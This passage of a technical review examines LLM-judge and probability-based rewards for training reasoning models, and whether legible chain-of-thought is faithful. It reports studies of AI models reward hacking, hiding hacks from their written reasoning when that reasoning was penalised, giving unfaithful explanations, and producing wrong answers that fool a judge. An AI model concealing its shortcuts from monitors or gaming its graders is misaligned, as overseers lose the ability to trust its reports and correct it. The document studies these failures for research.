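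GRPO usually gives each output one reward and subtracts the group's mean, so a bonus like this cancels out. A judge's score therefore can't both be safe in the 1999 sense and influence output-level GRPO. Potentials can still help when training assigns credit step by step, because the bonus arrives as soon as the model takes a good step. *SHAPE* (2026) does this for segments of a reasoning trace, with a discount that depends on each segment's length.

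A bonus for a convincing trace lets the policy keep the 0.9. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds such a bonus from a learned scorer and presents it as leaving the best policy unchanged. It uses the scorer's value for the text so far as the potential, with zero for the bare question, so the bonuses over a whole output sum to the score of the finished response. That score varies between outputs, so the final potential is not fixed at zero and the potential-based shaping theorem does not apply. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a policy when using a tool turns a wrong provisional answer into a right one, makes a more careful claim. It describes its link to potential-based shaping as an argument for soundness, because GRPO normalises the signal and the provisional answer only approximates the value of a state.

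Even a small bonus for the judge's score can teach the policy a less accurate method. Suppose the policy can approach a kind of problem in two ways. Method A is right 70% of the time, and the judge gives its traces 0.3 on average. Method B is right 65% of the time, and its traces get 0.9 on average. If a right answer earns 1 and the judge's score has a weight of 0.1, method A earns 0.73 on average and method B earns 0.74. Every right output still earns more than any wrong one, but training favours method B. The margin that protects right answers in the listener reward would not prevent this, although the listener formula makes it less likely by rewarding only traces that point to the correct image.

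*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes another problem, which is that a bonus given at every step can add up and favour longer attempts. A single bonus for reaching a milestone avoids this accumulation, but the paper notes that it can still change which attempts score highest.

### The policy as its own reader

Using the policy itself to give the graded score takes the least compute. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the policy write a trace and an answer, replaces that answer with the reference answer, and runs the policy over the result. The reward is the average probability that the policy gives to the reference answer's tokens. A trace that leads towards the right answer makes those tokens more probable.

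Yu, Ji and colleagues average an answer's token probabilities. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but it overreacts to small differences such as a synonym. For example, if one answer has token probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and another has 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the products differ by a factor of five, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. The average can also underreact, since a policy that gives the decisive first token a 1% chance still gets 0.54. In practice, the average worked far better. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, the trained model reached 55.4% with the average and 33.5% with the product-based reward.

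Yu, Ji and colleagues take two more steps to make the reward steadier. First, they subtract the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer with no trace, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted number is the same for all eight sampled outputs, so the clipping probably matters more than the subtraction. It gives zero to every trace that makes the right answer less likely than no trace does. Second, they drop questions whose eight rewards are too close together. Accuracy on TheoremQA fell by 2.7 points without the first step and by 2.9 without the second.

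Yu, Ji and colleagues trained on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics and compared the result with training on a rule-based check of the final answer. These are average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based check | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

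RLPR may have won mainly because it made fewer mistakes about which answers were right, and most of this advantage probably has little to do with the score being graded. Rules are bad at checking free-form answers. Judged against human labels of sampled answers, the rule-based check had an AUC of only 0.61 on general questions, compared with 0.95 on mathematics. A trained verifier model reached 0.69 on the general questions, and RLPR's probability reward beat that by at least 20%.

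A fairer way to test whether a graded reward helps is to add the probability reward to a check that already works. Yu, Ji and colleagues did this on mathematical training data. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA and fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva, another set of quantitative problems. This version of TheoremQA has 747 questions, so the four-point gain is about one and a half standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. The results don't settle whether the graded reward helped.

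The reference answer keeps RLPR from rewarding a confident wrong answer, but it also ties the reward to one wording. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that such rewards overfit to the reference. They add a bonus when the policy's own answer is less probable than the reference, within a limit that widens as the policy becomes more confident of the reference. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, against 50.0% for RLPR. Nearly all of this difference comes from the competition problems of AIME 2024, where DARL scored 23.3% and RLPR 16.3%, and without AIME it shrinks to 0.2 points. The gains were larger on tasks with many acceptable answers, averaging 12.4 points on programming and 3.4 on writing, which fits their argument better.

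### Rewarding a rising probability

RLPR reads the probability of the right answer once, at the end of the trace. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, read it after every step. They cut the trace at line breaks and full stops, append a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and measure how probable the known answer has become. The gain from step k is

gain = log p(answer | steps 1 to k) − log p(answer | steps 1 to k − 1)

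In one example, a step that brings in Vieta's formulas for the roots of a cubic equation has a gain of 4.83, making the right answer about 125 times as probable. Routine algebra gains much less. In traces from several open models, correct solutions had a higher share of steps with positive gains than incorrect ones. Among correct solutions, those that GPT-5 judged coherent had a higher share of these steps than those it judged to be right by luck.

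Yoon and colleagues also prove that the average gain can't be negative when a model that is given the answer writes the steps. The proof uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the gain as how much more probable a step is from a model that has the answer than from one that doesn't. This makes sense as a measure of progress, but a step that just states the answer would also score very highly. The proof doesn't cover the policy itself, which has to find its steps without the answer.

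Each gain is a difference of potentials, with the log-probability of the answer as the potential. As with the other bonuses, though, the final potential isn't zero, so the gains sum to something that depends on the trace. The two versions of the reward move further from the 1999 form:

- Sparse-PACR pays the share of steps with a positive gain and ignores their size. A trace with gains of −2, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 gets nowhere and scores 80%. A trace with one leap of +3 and four steps of −0.1 scores 20%.
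- Dense-PACR gives each step a discounted sum of the gains from that step onward, scaled to between 0 and 1 within the group.

Yoon and colleagues kept the outcome reward in both the dense and sparse versions of PACR and compared them with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three runs, dense PACR raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 49.6% to 52.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 54.6% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. Sparse PACR gained between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

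The averages give AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the same weight as much larger benchmarks. With dense PACR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Those four extra problems account for 2.7 points of the 3-point average gain, while the changes on the other four benchmarks ranged from −0.5 to +1.0. The evidence is better for Qwen3-4B, which also improved by 8.2 points on OlympiadBench. A graded signal at each step probably helps, but by less than the averages suggest.

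### A frozen outside judge

Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside judge. For each problem, Qwen3-8B wrote 16 solutions. Gemini compared their reasoning in pairs in a small tournament, and each solution got a score for how strongly Gemini preferred it. The training code standardised these scores within each group of 16, multiplied them by 0.1, and added them to the reward for a correct answer and proper format.

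The weight is small enough that the judge's score can't outweigh correctness. In a group of 16, no two standardised scores can differ by more than about 5.7, so the judge can close at most 0.57 of the one-point gap between a right and a wrong answer. The listener reward has the same kind of margin. But if a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the small weight stops mattering when the training code divides by the group's standard deviation, as with the listener term.

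The policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps, averaged over three runs, which is a modest reduction. Even the version of the tournament with the fewest comparisons takes about 29 per group, and each training step covers 64 groups, so the judge is called nearly 2,000 times per step. The experiment had no arm with written marks or random preferences, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the fine-grained readout.

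The same method helped more when a policy learned to handle a ketchup bottle with a simulated robot arm. The task gave a reward only for success. A vision-language model, Qwen 3.6 35B, scored progress from ten frames of each attempt, and the training code added these scores to the reward. Without the scores, the policy needed about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate. Averaged over five runs, the final success rate was 76% with the scores and 69% without them.

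The robot's bonus is the progress score itself, not the change in it, so a slow success could earn a larger bonus than a fast one. By default, Kwok and colleagues limit this risk by adding scores only to successful attempts. They measured success with the simulator, so the improvement is real whatever behavior the bonus encouraged.

### A judge that changes with the policy

A policy that improves might outgrow a frozen judge's fixed standard. Two studies tested this by training the same policy with no judge, with a frozen judge, and with a judge updated during training.

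*Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) trained a vision-language model to choose how much to reason about a picture or video. One of the seven parts of its reward came from a judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored whether the trace's claims about times, places and objects matched what was visible. Every 100 steps, Kulkarni and Fazli trained the judge to prefer the highest-reward outputs for each question over the lowest-reward ones. Correctness dominated the total reward, so a well-grounded trace with a wrong answer was still treated as the worse output.

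*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings. The judge is a copy of the policy that receives the same recording and compares eight traces in pairs. Each trace gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its average over its opponents is added to the usual outcome reward. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the judge if its accuracy on a batch of training questions is at least as high as the old judge's. The frozen judge used for comparison was Ke-Omni-R, a separate model built on the same base.

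| Test | No judge | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (Kulkarni and Fazli) | 54.1% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| EMMA (Kulkarni and Fazli) | 25.7% | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| Video-MMMU (Kulkarni and Fazli) | 55.5% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| MMAU test-mini (Fan and colleagues) | 74.6% | 75.1% | 76.1% |

On average, the frozen judge added 0.1 points and the updated judge added 1.2. The pattern is the same in both studies, but the gaps are small. MMAU test-mini has 1,000 questions, so the updated judge's one-point lead over the frozen one is ten questions, and Fan and colleagues trained each version only once. They treat differences of a fraction of a point as ties.

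The updated judges also had advantages besides being up to date. Kulkarni and Fazli's judge learned from pairs that mostly reflect which answers were right, so each update gave it information from the answer key that the frozen judge never got. A judge trained once on such pairs and then frozen would have separated the two effects. Fan and colleagues' frozen judge was a different model from their updated one, which they acknowledge. Their cleaner test kept their own judge and varied how often they replaced it:

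| Steps between updates | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini | 74.6% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.1% |

Updating the judge every 50 steps erased the whole gain over training without a judge, and updating it every 1,000 steps erased most of it. Fan and colleagues attribute the loss at 50 steps to instability. If the judge changes too often, it may score a trace high at one step and low at the next, so the policy has no consistent target. The results fit this explanation, but the best and worst intervals differ by 1.5 points, and Fan and colleagues chose the best interval on the same test that they report. On three other tests, they ran only the 200-step version, which beat training without a judge by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points. They report no results for a frozen judge on those tests.

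The judge in AudioRSI changed how the policy writes. Fan and colleagues searched 1,000 traces for typical phrases. Wording that marks a premise and a deduction appeared in 94.4% of the traces, against 62.7% after training without a judge, and explicit justifications rose from 3.5% to 22.2%. The use of these phrases grew far more than accuracy did. Fan and colleagues note that keyword counts measure wording and rise with length. They also note that a judge that could not hear the recording would be unable to check the trace's claims about it.

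### When density helps, and what freezing costs

A graded score should help most when the policy rarely succeeds. If the policy solves a question 2% of the time, 72% of its groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer. At a 30% success rate, fewer than 1% do. This may partly explain why the outside judge helped more with the robot, whose only reward came at the end of a long series of actions, than with Qwen3-8B on MATH, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

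When every answer in a group is wrong, the judge can only rank wrong answers. This is useful if it ranks them by how close they came to a right solution, and harmful if it ranks them by polish. RLPR got better results by filtering out questions whose answers received nearly equal rewards, including many questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. A dense reward is supposed to make such groups useful for training, but in RLPR the small reward differences within them may have been mostly noise.

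When every answer in a group is right, the judge's scores can only improve how the policy reaches its answers. This may make the reasoning sounder or shorter, and it may carry over to harder questions, but it also trains the policy on any quirks in the judge's scoring.

Freezing the judge gives the policy a stable target and makes the training curve easier to interpret, because a rise in the score has to come from the policy's outputs. When the policy judges itself, a policy that becomes more confident in a mistake will also score that mistake more highly. Huang and colleagues list overconfidence and a collapse into near-identical answers among the known failures of rewards that a model derives from itself without a reference. The self-scoring methods above avoid relying on the policy's opinion alone. RLPR and PACR measure the probability of a known answer, and AudioRSI keeps the outcome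 reward and checks each new judge's accuracy before using it.

A frozen judge has fixed blind spots, which the policy has the whole run to find, and it also takes extra computing. The amount depends on the design. RLPR needs one more pass through the policy for each output, and PACR needs one for each step of a trace. A separate judge also needs memory for a second model, or fees to use someone else's model, and pairwise comparison multiplies the number of times the judge has to read the outputs. In Kulkarni and Fazli's experiments, the judge was as large as the policy.

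Updating the judge removes the fixed target, but something has to keep the judge accurate. Kulkarni and Fazli use pairs sorted mainly by correctness, and Fan and colleagues use accuracy on training questions. Both methods need an answer key, so neither would carry over directly to tasks where a judge is the only source of reward.

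## Does reasoning that another model can follow show how the answer was reached?

A frozen judge scores only the text the policy wrote. That text may not show how the policy reached its answer, because a model can settle on an answer for one reason and write down another.

### Correct, legible and faithful

A trace is correct if its steps and conclusion are true, legible if a reader can easily check it, and faithful if it reflects what determined the policy's answer. Suppose a prompt asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the user adds a guess. Here are four made-up outputs:

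| Trace | What determined the answer | Correct | Legible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By the usual considerations, it is not prime." | The user's guess, "not prime" | Yes | No | No |
| "2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, and 11² is more than 91, so it is prime." | The user's guess, "prime" | No | Yes | No |
| "89 97 → 91 P" | Its closeness to the primes 89 and 97 | No | No | Yes |
| "7 × 13 = 91, so it is not prime." | The user's guess, "not prime" | Yes | Yes | No |

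In the last row, the argument is sound and anyone can check it, but the policy would have answered "prime" if the user had guessed that. Readers can't tell this from the text, so someone has to change the guess and run the policy again to find out.

Rewarding reasoning that another model can follow encourages legibility. Whether it also makes the reasoning more faithful is an empirical question. It might, because if a policy really works out its answer in the text, the text must contain what the answer needs, and a reader could use it too. But a reader can also use steps that the policy never relied on, so legible reasoning isn't necessarily faithful.

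### One measure for the reader, one for the policy

Yu and colleagues measure the two properties separately. The sufficiency score, which asks whether a verifier model gives the same answer from the trace with and without the question, is about the reader. Their other measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is about the policy. They cut the trace after its first k tokens, make the policy answer at once, and record p_k, the probability it gives to the answer it eventually chose. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

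CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. If the policy gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 from the first token of a ten-token trace, CIR is 0, and the trace made no difference. If the probability is 0.05 for nine tokens and jumps to 0.95 at the tenth, CIR is 0.64. If the jump comes at the sixth token, CIR is 0.36. The fixed-sentence test on the listener-trained policy applied the same idea more crudely, by cutting the whole trace at once.

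A high CIR means that the answer depends on the trace, but this dependence is only part of faithfulness. A policy that copies its choice from an unsupported last sentence in the trace would also have a very high CIR.

For the sufficiency score, Yu and colleagues delete the policy's answer wherever it occurs in the trace. Otherwise the verifier could copy a stated conclusion, as the image listener could, and every trace that states one would count as sufficient. The deletion works by exact match, so if the answer is "12", the word "twelve" would remain in the trace.

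Sufficiency is a permissive test, as Yu and colleagues note, because a trace can skip necessary steps and still lead the verifier to an answer. The formula also compares the verifier's two answers only with each other, so a trace that works out 12 km/h counts as sufficient even if the policy then answers 12.5. A low score is more informative because it means the verifier could not get the answer from the trace alone.

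### What outcome-only training does to a trace

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words, rotating a matrix and solving small sudokus. The reward depended only on a rule that scored each answer. CIR fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. In 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the policy's answer was in effect fixed before it started writing.

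On a matrix task, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. In the clearest case, a Llama model of the same size, after training, wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, copying the phrase from the instructions.

The likely explanation is that the policy didn't need to reason on these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately, with everything else unchanged. On tasks where CIR and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, the policies that wrote traces finished about 5 points behind the ones that didn't. Where at least one of the measures ended high, the policies that wrote traces finished 18 points ahead. A low CIR thus identified tasks where the trace didn't help the policy reach its answer.

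This is less worrying for mathematics. On the hardest problems in MATH, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Below that, sufficiency fell in 63% of tasks. A policy seems to keep using its reasoning when it has no other way to get the reward. Most experiments on judge rewards use mathematics, so they probably start from traces that the policy already uses.

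### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to train the policy on good reasoning before reinforcement learning, using traces from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with the answers removed. They tested this on eight tasks where the reasoning had almost no causal importance (CIR) or sufficiency. With 64 traces, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50% with the larger sets of traces.

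The other fix adds either the sufficiency score or CIR to the outcome reward and needs no expert traces. Adding either measure raised it and generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. In three further runs with CIR in the reward, final accuracy again held up, though the policy learned more slowly at first. Yu and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with the sufficiency reward because its verifier, GPT-4o-mini, is billed per call.

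Rewarding the policy for traces that an outside model could follow also made its own answers depend more on those traces. This is the best evidence here that legibility and faithfulness go together.

Part of that link may be trivial, however. In Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, longer traces scored higher on both measures, with correlations of 0.70 for CIR and 0.59 for sufficiency. A trace that has shrunk to a stock phrase scores zero on both. Any reward that prevents this shrinkage would therefore raise both scores, whether or not clearer traces are more faithful. A fairer test would compare traces of similar length.

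The policy can also raise each reward through a shortcut. For sufficiency, it can repeat the question inside its trace, because the verifier then has the question both times. Yu and colleagues anticipated this and rescored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The gains shrank somewhat or not at all, so copying the question does not explain them. For CIR, the policy can become worse at answering without a trace. This also makes the answer depend on the trace, as happened with the listener-trained policy.

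The added rewards increased the share of traces with concrete steps and explicit calculations. They did not help the policy solve tasks on which it started near zero, where the expert traces had an advantage. The rewards are based on how a trace reads, so they don't show the policy how to do a task such as rotating a matrix.

### Paying for agreement

Yu and colleagues' verifier reads a whole trace, whereas *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (by Nithin Sivakumaran and colleagues) gives its listener models only part of one. The method, REMUL, cuts each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three listeners each continue from every cut to their own answer, for a total of nine attempts per output. The policy gets a point for each attempt that ends in the policy's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

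The policies were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, trained on 1,250 questions. To test faithfulness, Sivakumaran and colleagues asked questions twice, the second time with a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A". Where the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the policy's explanation credited the hint. The policies had no training on such hints. Here are the averages over four benchmarks of logic and multi-step deduction:

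| Training | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: credits the hint | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: credits the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL (agreement, then a correction step) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

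Training on agreement alone raised the share of explanations that credited the hint by about 4 points and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4. The rise in that share is small. On one benchmark, which has only 120 questions, 4 points is at most five cases. But the share rose on all four benchmarks for both policies, which would rarely happen by chance.

Combining correctness and agreement in one reward led to lower accuracy than no training and no gain on hints. The weighting may be part of the reason. A right answer earned 3 points and full agreement earned 9, so a wrong answer that every listener reached scored 9, while a right answer with five matches scored 8. Sivakumaran and colleagues instead trained on agreement first, then corrected the answers by fitting a small set of extra model weights to the right ones. This second step counted only the answer tokens, so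 it did not directly train the trace.

The correction brought accuracy to 53.0% for both policies, above where they started, and kept about 2.5 of the 4 points gained on hints. The rest was plausibly lost because, when a trace leads to a wrong answer and training pushes the answer token towards the right one, the policy learns to rely slightly less on its trace.

The hint test is a narrow measure of faithfulness because it checks for particular words in the explanation, and a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing by name. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that for some models, other faithfulness measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. REMUL also did better on two tests that don't depend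 on particular words. One cuts the trace short and makes the policy answer at once, and the other inserts mistakes into the trace and lets the policy continue. After REMUL training, the policy's accuracy depended more on having an intact trace, by up to 4.6 points on the early-answer test.

The rise in the early-answer score is also evidence that REMUL did not teach the policy to announce its answer in the first line. Doing so would be the simplest way to win the listeners' agreement, since REMUL deletes nothing from the part they read, but the policy could then answer correctly wherever its reasoning was cut off, and its score would fall. A trace can do well on both measures if it opens with a clear approach and reaches the answer later, because the listeners can keep reasoning while the early-answer test forces an immediate reply.

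### Agreement on a shared mistake

The agreement reward itself probably caused the drop in accuracy. In the earlier example, a cyclist rides out at 15 km/h and back at 10. If the policy's traces begin with the two travel times, two of the three listeners might then average the speeds, while the third divides the total distance by the total time. An output that answers 12.5 km/h would match six of the listeners' nine attempts, and one that gives the correct answer, 12, would match three. In a group with two outputs of each kind, GRPO would give the wrong ones an advantage of +1 and the right ones −1.

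If the listeners mostly solve a question by themselves, agreement works like a majority vote and rewards right answers. If they share a misconception, the policy gets a higher reward for repeating it. A trace that began by explaining that the slower leg takes longer, and so counts for more, might bring all three listeners to 12 and earn the full 9 points. REMUL is meant to encourage such traces, but the policy has to produce one by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

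Listeners from different developers share fewer mistakes, and Sivakumaran and colleagues found that fewer or less varied listeners gave smaller gains in accuracy and faithfulness. But their pool still includes the starting model of whichever policy they were training, and that model shares the policy's original blind spots, as the image listener does.

The listener reward for images avoids this problem because it uses the probability of the right answer. Its weakness is that, unlike an agreement reward, it gives no credit for a trace that accurately shows how the policy reached a wrong answer. A reward aimed purely at faithfulness has to reward such traces, which is probably why it lowers accuracy.

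### A penalty on the words

Yu and colleagues and Sivakumaran and colleagues both reward a trace for where it leads. Scoring it for what it mentions can have the opposite effect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

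Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the traces would have thought the penalty was working.

If the solution features track the number of hacks, which is only roughly true, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 in its traces and left out 11. It mentioned about 80 of the 126 and left out 46. Mentioned hacks fell by about a tenth, far less than the suspicious vocabulary did, while unmentioned hacks quadrupled. So a count of suspicious words was a poor guide even to how often the model disclosed a hack.

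In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less, though there was only one small run of each kind. It does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which can increase in any run that rewards hacking. OpenAI's earlier report *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) also found that penalising a model's written intentions could teach it to hide them.

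Google's mistake was not unusual. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of one model's reasoning traces to the reward function. The same error affected two other models. Judges that read whole outputs expose the reasoning to the reward function by design.

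### When scoring a trace makes it more informative

Whether a score improves a trace depends on the easiest way for the policy to raise it. Under Google's penalty, the policy only had to leave out any mention of the shortcut, which worked just as well unmentioned. The CIR reward changes only if the policy's answer changes when the trace is cut, so the policy has to put something into the text that it then uses, even if that is just a bare conclusion.

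Sufficiency and agreement fall between these cases. A vague trace can't lead a reader to an answer, so both rewards push the policy to write out steps. A reader can learn more about the problem from these steps, but may learn nothing about the policy. Like the trace that correctly factors 91, the steps can be an argument that the policy assembled after choosing its answer on other grounds. A good argument of this kind can even make oversight harder. In a British government simulation that Exame describes, a model checking an agent's logs missed more violations when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

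A readable trace is most likely to misrepresent how the answer was reached on tasks that the policy can do without reasoning. On Yu and colleagues' easier puzzles, the answer was settled before the trace began, so rewarding only clarity could produce clear explanations of decisions already made. On hard mathematics, the policy needs its intermediate steps, so making them readable shows more of how it reaches the answer. Training a copy of the policy to answer without a trace shows which case applies, but requires a second run.

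Training a model before reinforcement learning can also make its trace more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge cues in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded following such cues. Afterwards, 6% of the model's responses exploited a cue without mentioning it, against 88% for a model without the earlier training. The trained model acknowledged the influence of cues 94% of the time.

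Like Google's penalty, this training targeted what a model writes about its shortcuts, but it increased disclosure instead of reducing it. Turpin and colleagues had planted the cues, so they knew what a faithful trace should mention. They did not reward the acknowledgements during reinforcement learning, which left the policy with no incentive to hide them. Their method made the shortcuts visible but did not remove the incentive to take them. It is also harder to apply to influences that nobody planted, because the trainers don't know what a faithful trace should mention.

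A judge reading a finished trace has no such knowledge either, so a developer who rewards traces needs a test of the policy that isn't part of the reward. Sivakumaran and colleagues' hint test could serve as one because they trained on agreement and measured hints separately. They also trained a version of Qwen3 directly to credit hints, which it then did 78% of the time, up from 66%. But its accuracy fell by nearly 5 points, and its score on the hint test was no longer a good indicator of whether it would disclose anything else.

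## Why does a judge that lacks the right answer reward plausible errors?

The listener reward, RLPR and PACR all score a trace against a known answer. Without one, the judge has to decide whether an output is right. Zhou trained a policy only on such verdicts, using maths problems whose answer key was hidden from both the policy and the judge. The policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted and got no better at maths.

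### The arithmetic of acceptance

A judge's acceptance rate depends on the policy's accuracy, the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR):

acceptance = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

In one of Zhou's runs, the trained policy was right about 20% of the time, and the judge accepted 96.5% of the right answers and 90.6% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would accept 193 of the 200 right ones and 725 of the 800 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is about 0.92, and the judge–truth gap, which is acceptance minus accuracy, is about 0.72. Only 21% of the accepted answers are right, so picking answers the judge accepts is hardly better than picking at random.

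Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the formula gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

The first term counts the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers that it rejects. The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. This bound is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can test how close the gap gets to it during training.

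The formula also shows why training on acceptance favours errors. If the judge's two rates stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds only TPR − FPR points to acceptance, because the judge might have accepted the wrong answer anyway. Each extra point of FPR adds 1 − accuracy points. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, and the policy was right 20.9% of the time. Ten more points of accuracy would have raised acceptance by 3.1 points, while ten more points of FPR would have raised it by 7.9. The gain from accuracy shrinks as the judge accepts more wrong answers, and after training, ten more points of accuracy would have added only 0.6 points.

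### What Zhou did and found

The policies were open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K. To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the models' thinking mode and required replies in a fixed data format with just an answer and a trace. The 4-billion-parameter model then solved 20.9% of the test problems, compared with 93% when it could work them out.

In each round of training, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then read each question, answer and trace, and scored the answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, and used direct preference optimisation to make the accepted ones more likely. After two rounds, Zhou checked the policy's answers to all 1,319 GSM8K test questions against the answer key, which never appeared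 in a prompt or a reward.

Averaged over three runs, acceptance rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between them grew from 0.51 to 0.74, so about two-thirds of the final gap existed before training. Running five rounds instead of two kept acceptance near 0.9 and made no reliable difference to accuracy.

At the start of training, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. Most training pairs therefore probably ranked one wrong answer above another, which taught the policy what kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

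A judge that shares the policy's weights could also have become more lenient during training. To rule this out, Zhou had a frozen copy of the starting model score wrong answers from before and after the first round. On a sample of 128 questions, the share of errors it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter policy, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter policy, and from 60% to 89% for the largest one. The judge was the same each time, so the answers had become more convincing. The errors it accepted after training were shorter on average, with a clean structure and wrong arithmetic.

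In a control, Zhou kept the training method and data but replaced the judge's verdict with the answer key. The judge–truth gap moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 3 points. With the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, but weaker evidence that they held back learning, because even a perfect reward improved this policy only slightly. Wang ran a similar control with separate, frozen judges. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy when rewarded for correct answers, but had no detectable gain when rewarded with the judge's score. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy had no detectable gain with either reward.

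### Where the gap stays small

Zhou repeated the experiment in settings where the policy makes fewer mistakes, with these results:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B with full reasoning, altered GSM8K problems | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
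| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Training used up more than 90% of the available room when reasoning was suppressed, compared with about half with full reasoning. On TruthfulQA the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the run with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because the policy gave few wrong answers. If the developer moved the same policy to problems it usually gets wrong, the gap could widen again.

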